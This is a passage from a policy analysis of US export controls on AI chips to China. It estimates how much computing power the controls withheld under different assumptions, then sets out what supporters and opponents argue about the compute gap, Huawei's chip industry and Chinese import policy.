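The negative result would mean that the controls had led China to acquire far more computing power than it would have bought freely. That is very unlikely so soon. A country that gathered 4.8 million H100-equivalents despite the controls would surely have wanted more than 3 million without them. Excluding that case, the controls may have prevented anything from almost none to about three quarters of the computing power China would otherwise have had. The approximation understates the effect, because some of the 2.8 million, such as chips bought before the controls, did not substitute for blocked chips. Subtracting 500,000 of these from both the actual total and the total expected without controls raises the middle estimate from 44 to 49 percent.

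Smuggling accounts for less of this uncertainty than the assumption about what China would have bought. Using Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's lowers the middle estimate from 44 to 39 percent, and using the top of Epoch AI's range lowers it to 20 percent. Changing the assumption about purchases gives results ranging from 7 to 60 percent.

The middle estimate also depends on the purpose of the controls. If the aim was to keep computing power off Chinese soil, where the armed forces could use it most securely, the rented chips don't count and the estimate rises to 64 percent. If the aim was to limit how many models Chinese companies can run, the H20s they bought should be compared by memory speed, which makes them equal to 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000. That correction alone lowers the estimate to between 10 and 20 percent.

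### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to the size of the remaining gap. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about nine times. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected a threefold American lead in the number of chips at the end of 2025, which understates the lead in computing capacity because the average American chip is more powerful.

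The gap also shows in individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. By that estimate, Colossus 2 has about two fifths of the computing power that ChinaTalk found for all Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. This comparison makes the national gap look wider than it is, because two or so other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and smuggled and rented chips are mostly elsewhere.

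The size of the gap doesn't prove that controls caused it, since American companies also have more money. But Chinese companies seem to want chips they can't get. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. The Institute for Progress estimated that with the B30A, a more powerful chip Nvidia had proposed for China, a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster at about 20 percent higher cost.

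Supporters also expect the controls to have more effect as training runs grow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 B200s, which would take more electricity and harder engineering. China has plenty of electricity, but connecting three times as many chips is difficult for any company.

Opponents argue that the controls are building up a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make them useless. Nvidia's software became good partly because the leading AI companies used it, found its faults and told Nvidia what to fix. Under the controls, some of that work goes to Huawei instead. Epoch AI thinks the same cycle could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though that cycle has barely begun. According to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip firms have largely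 overcome the American restrictions. Current production figures contradict that claim, but in an optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least four times China's total stock at the end of 2025.

Opponents can add that the controls have done little to delay Chinese laboratories, where delay matters most. American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, according to Freedom Frequency, despite having seven times the computing power. Supporters might give either of two plausible but untested answers, that the lead would be even smaller without controls or that computing power matters more for running millions of copies of a model than for training the first one.

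Much of the disagreement is about what would happen to Huawei if the controls ended. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, and if they went back to it, Huawei would lose customers and the experience gained from serving them. But the Chinese government was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips, and it limited imports of the H20 after the United States had agreed to allow them. It could also limit imports of any other chip that threatened Huawei's sales, admitting only as many as Chinese laboratories needed until Huawei caught up. In that case, relaxing the controls would give China more computing power in the short term without slowing its chip industry much.
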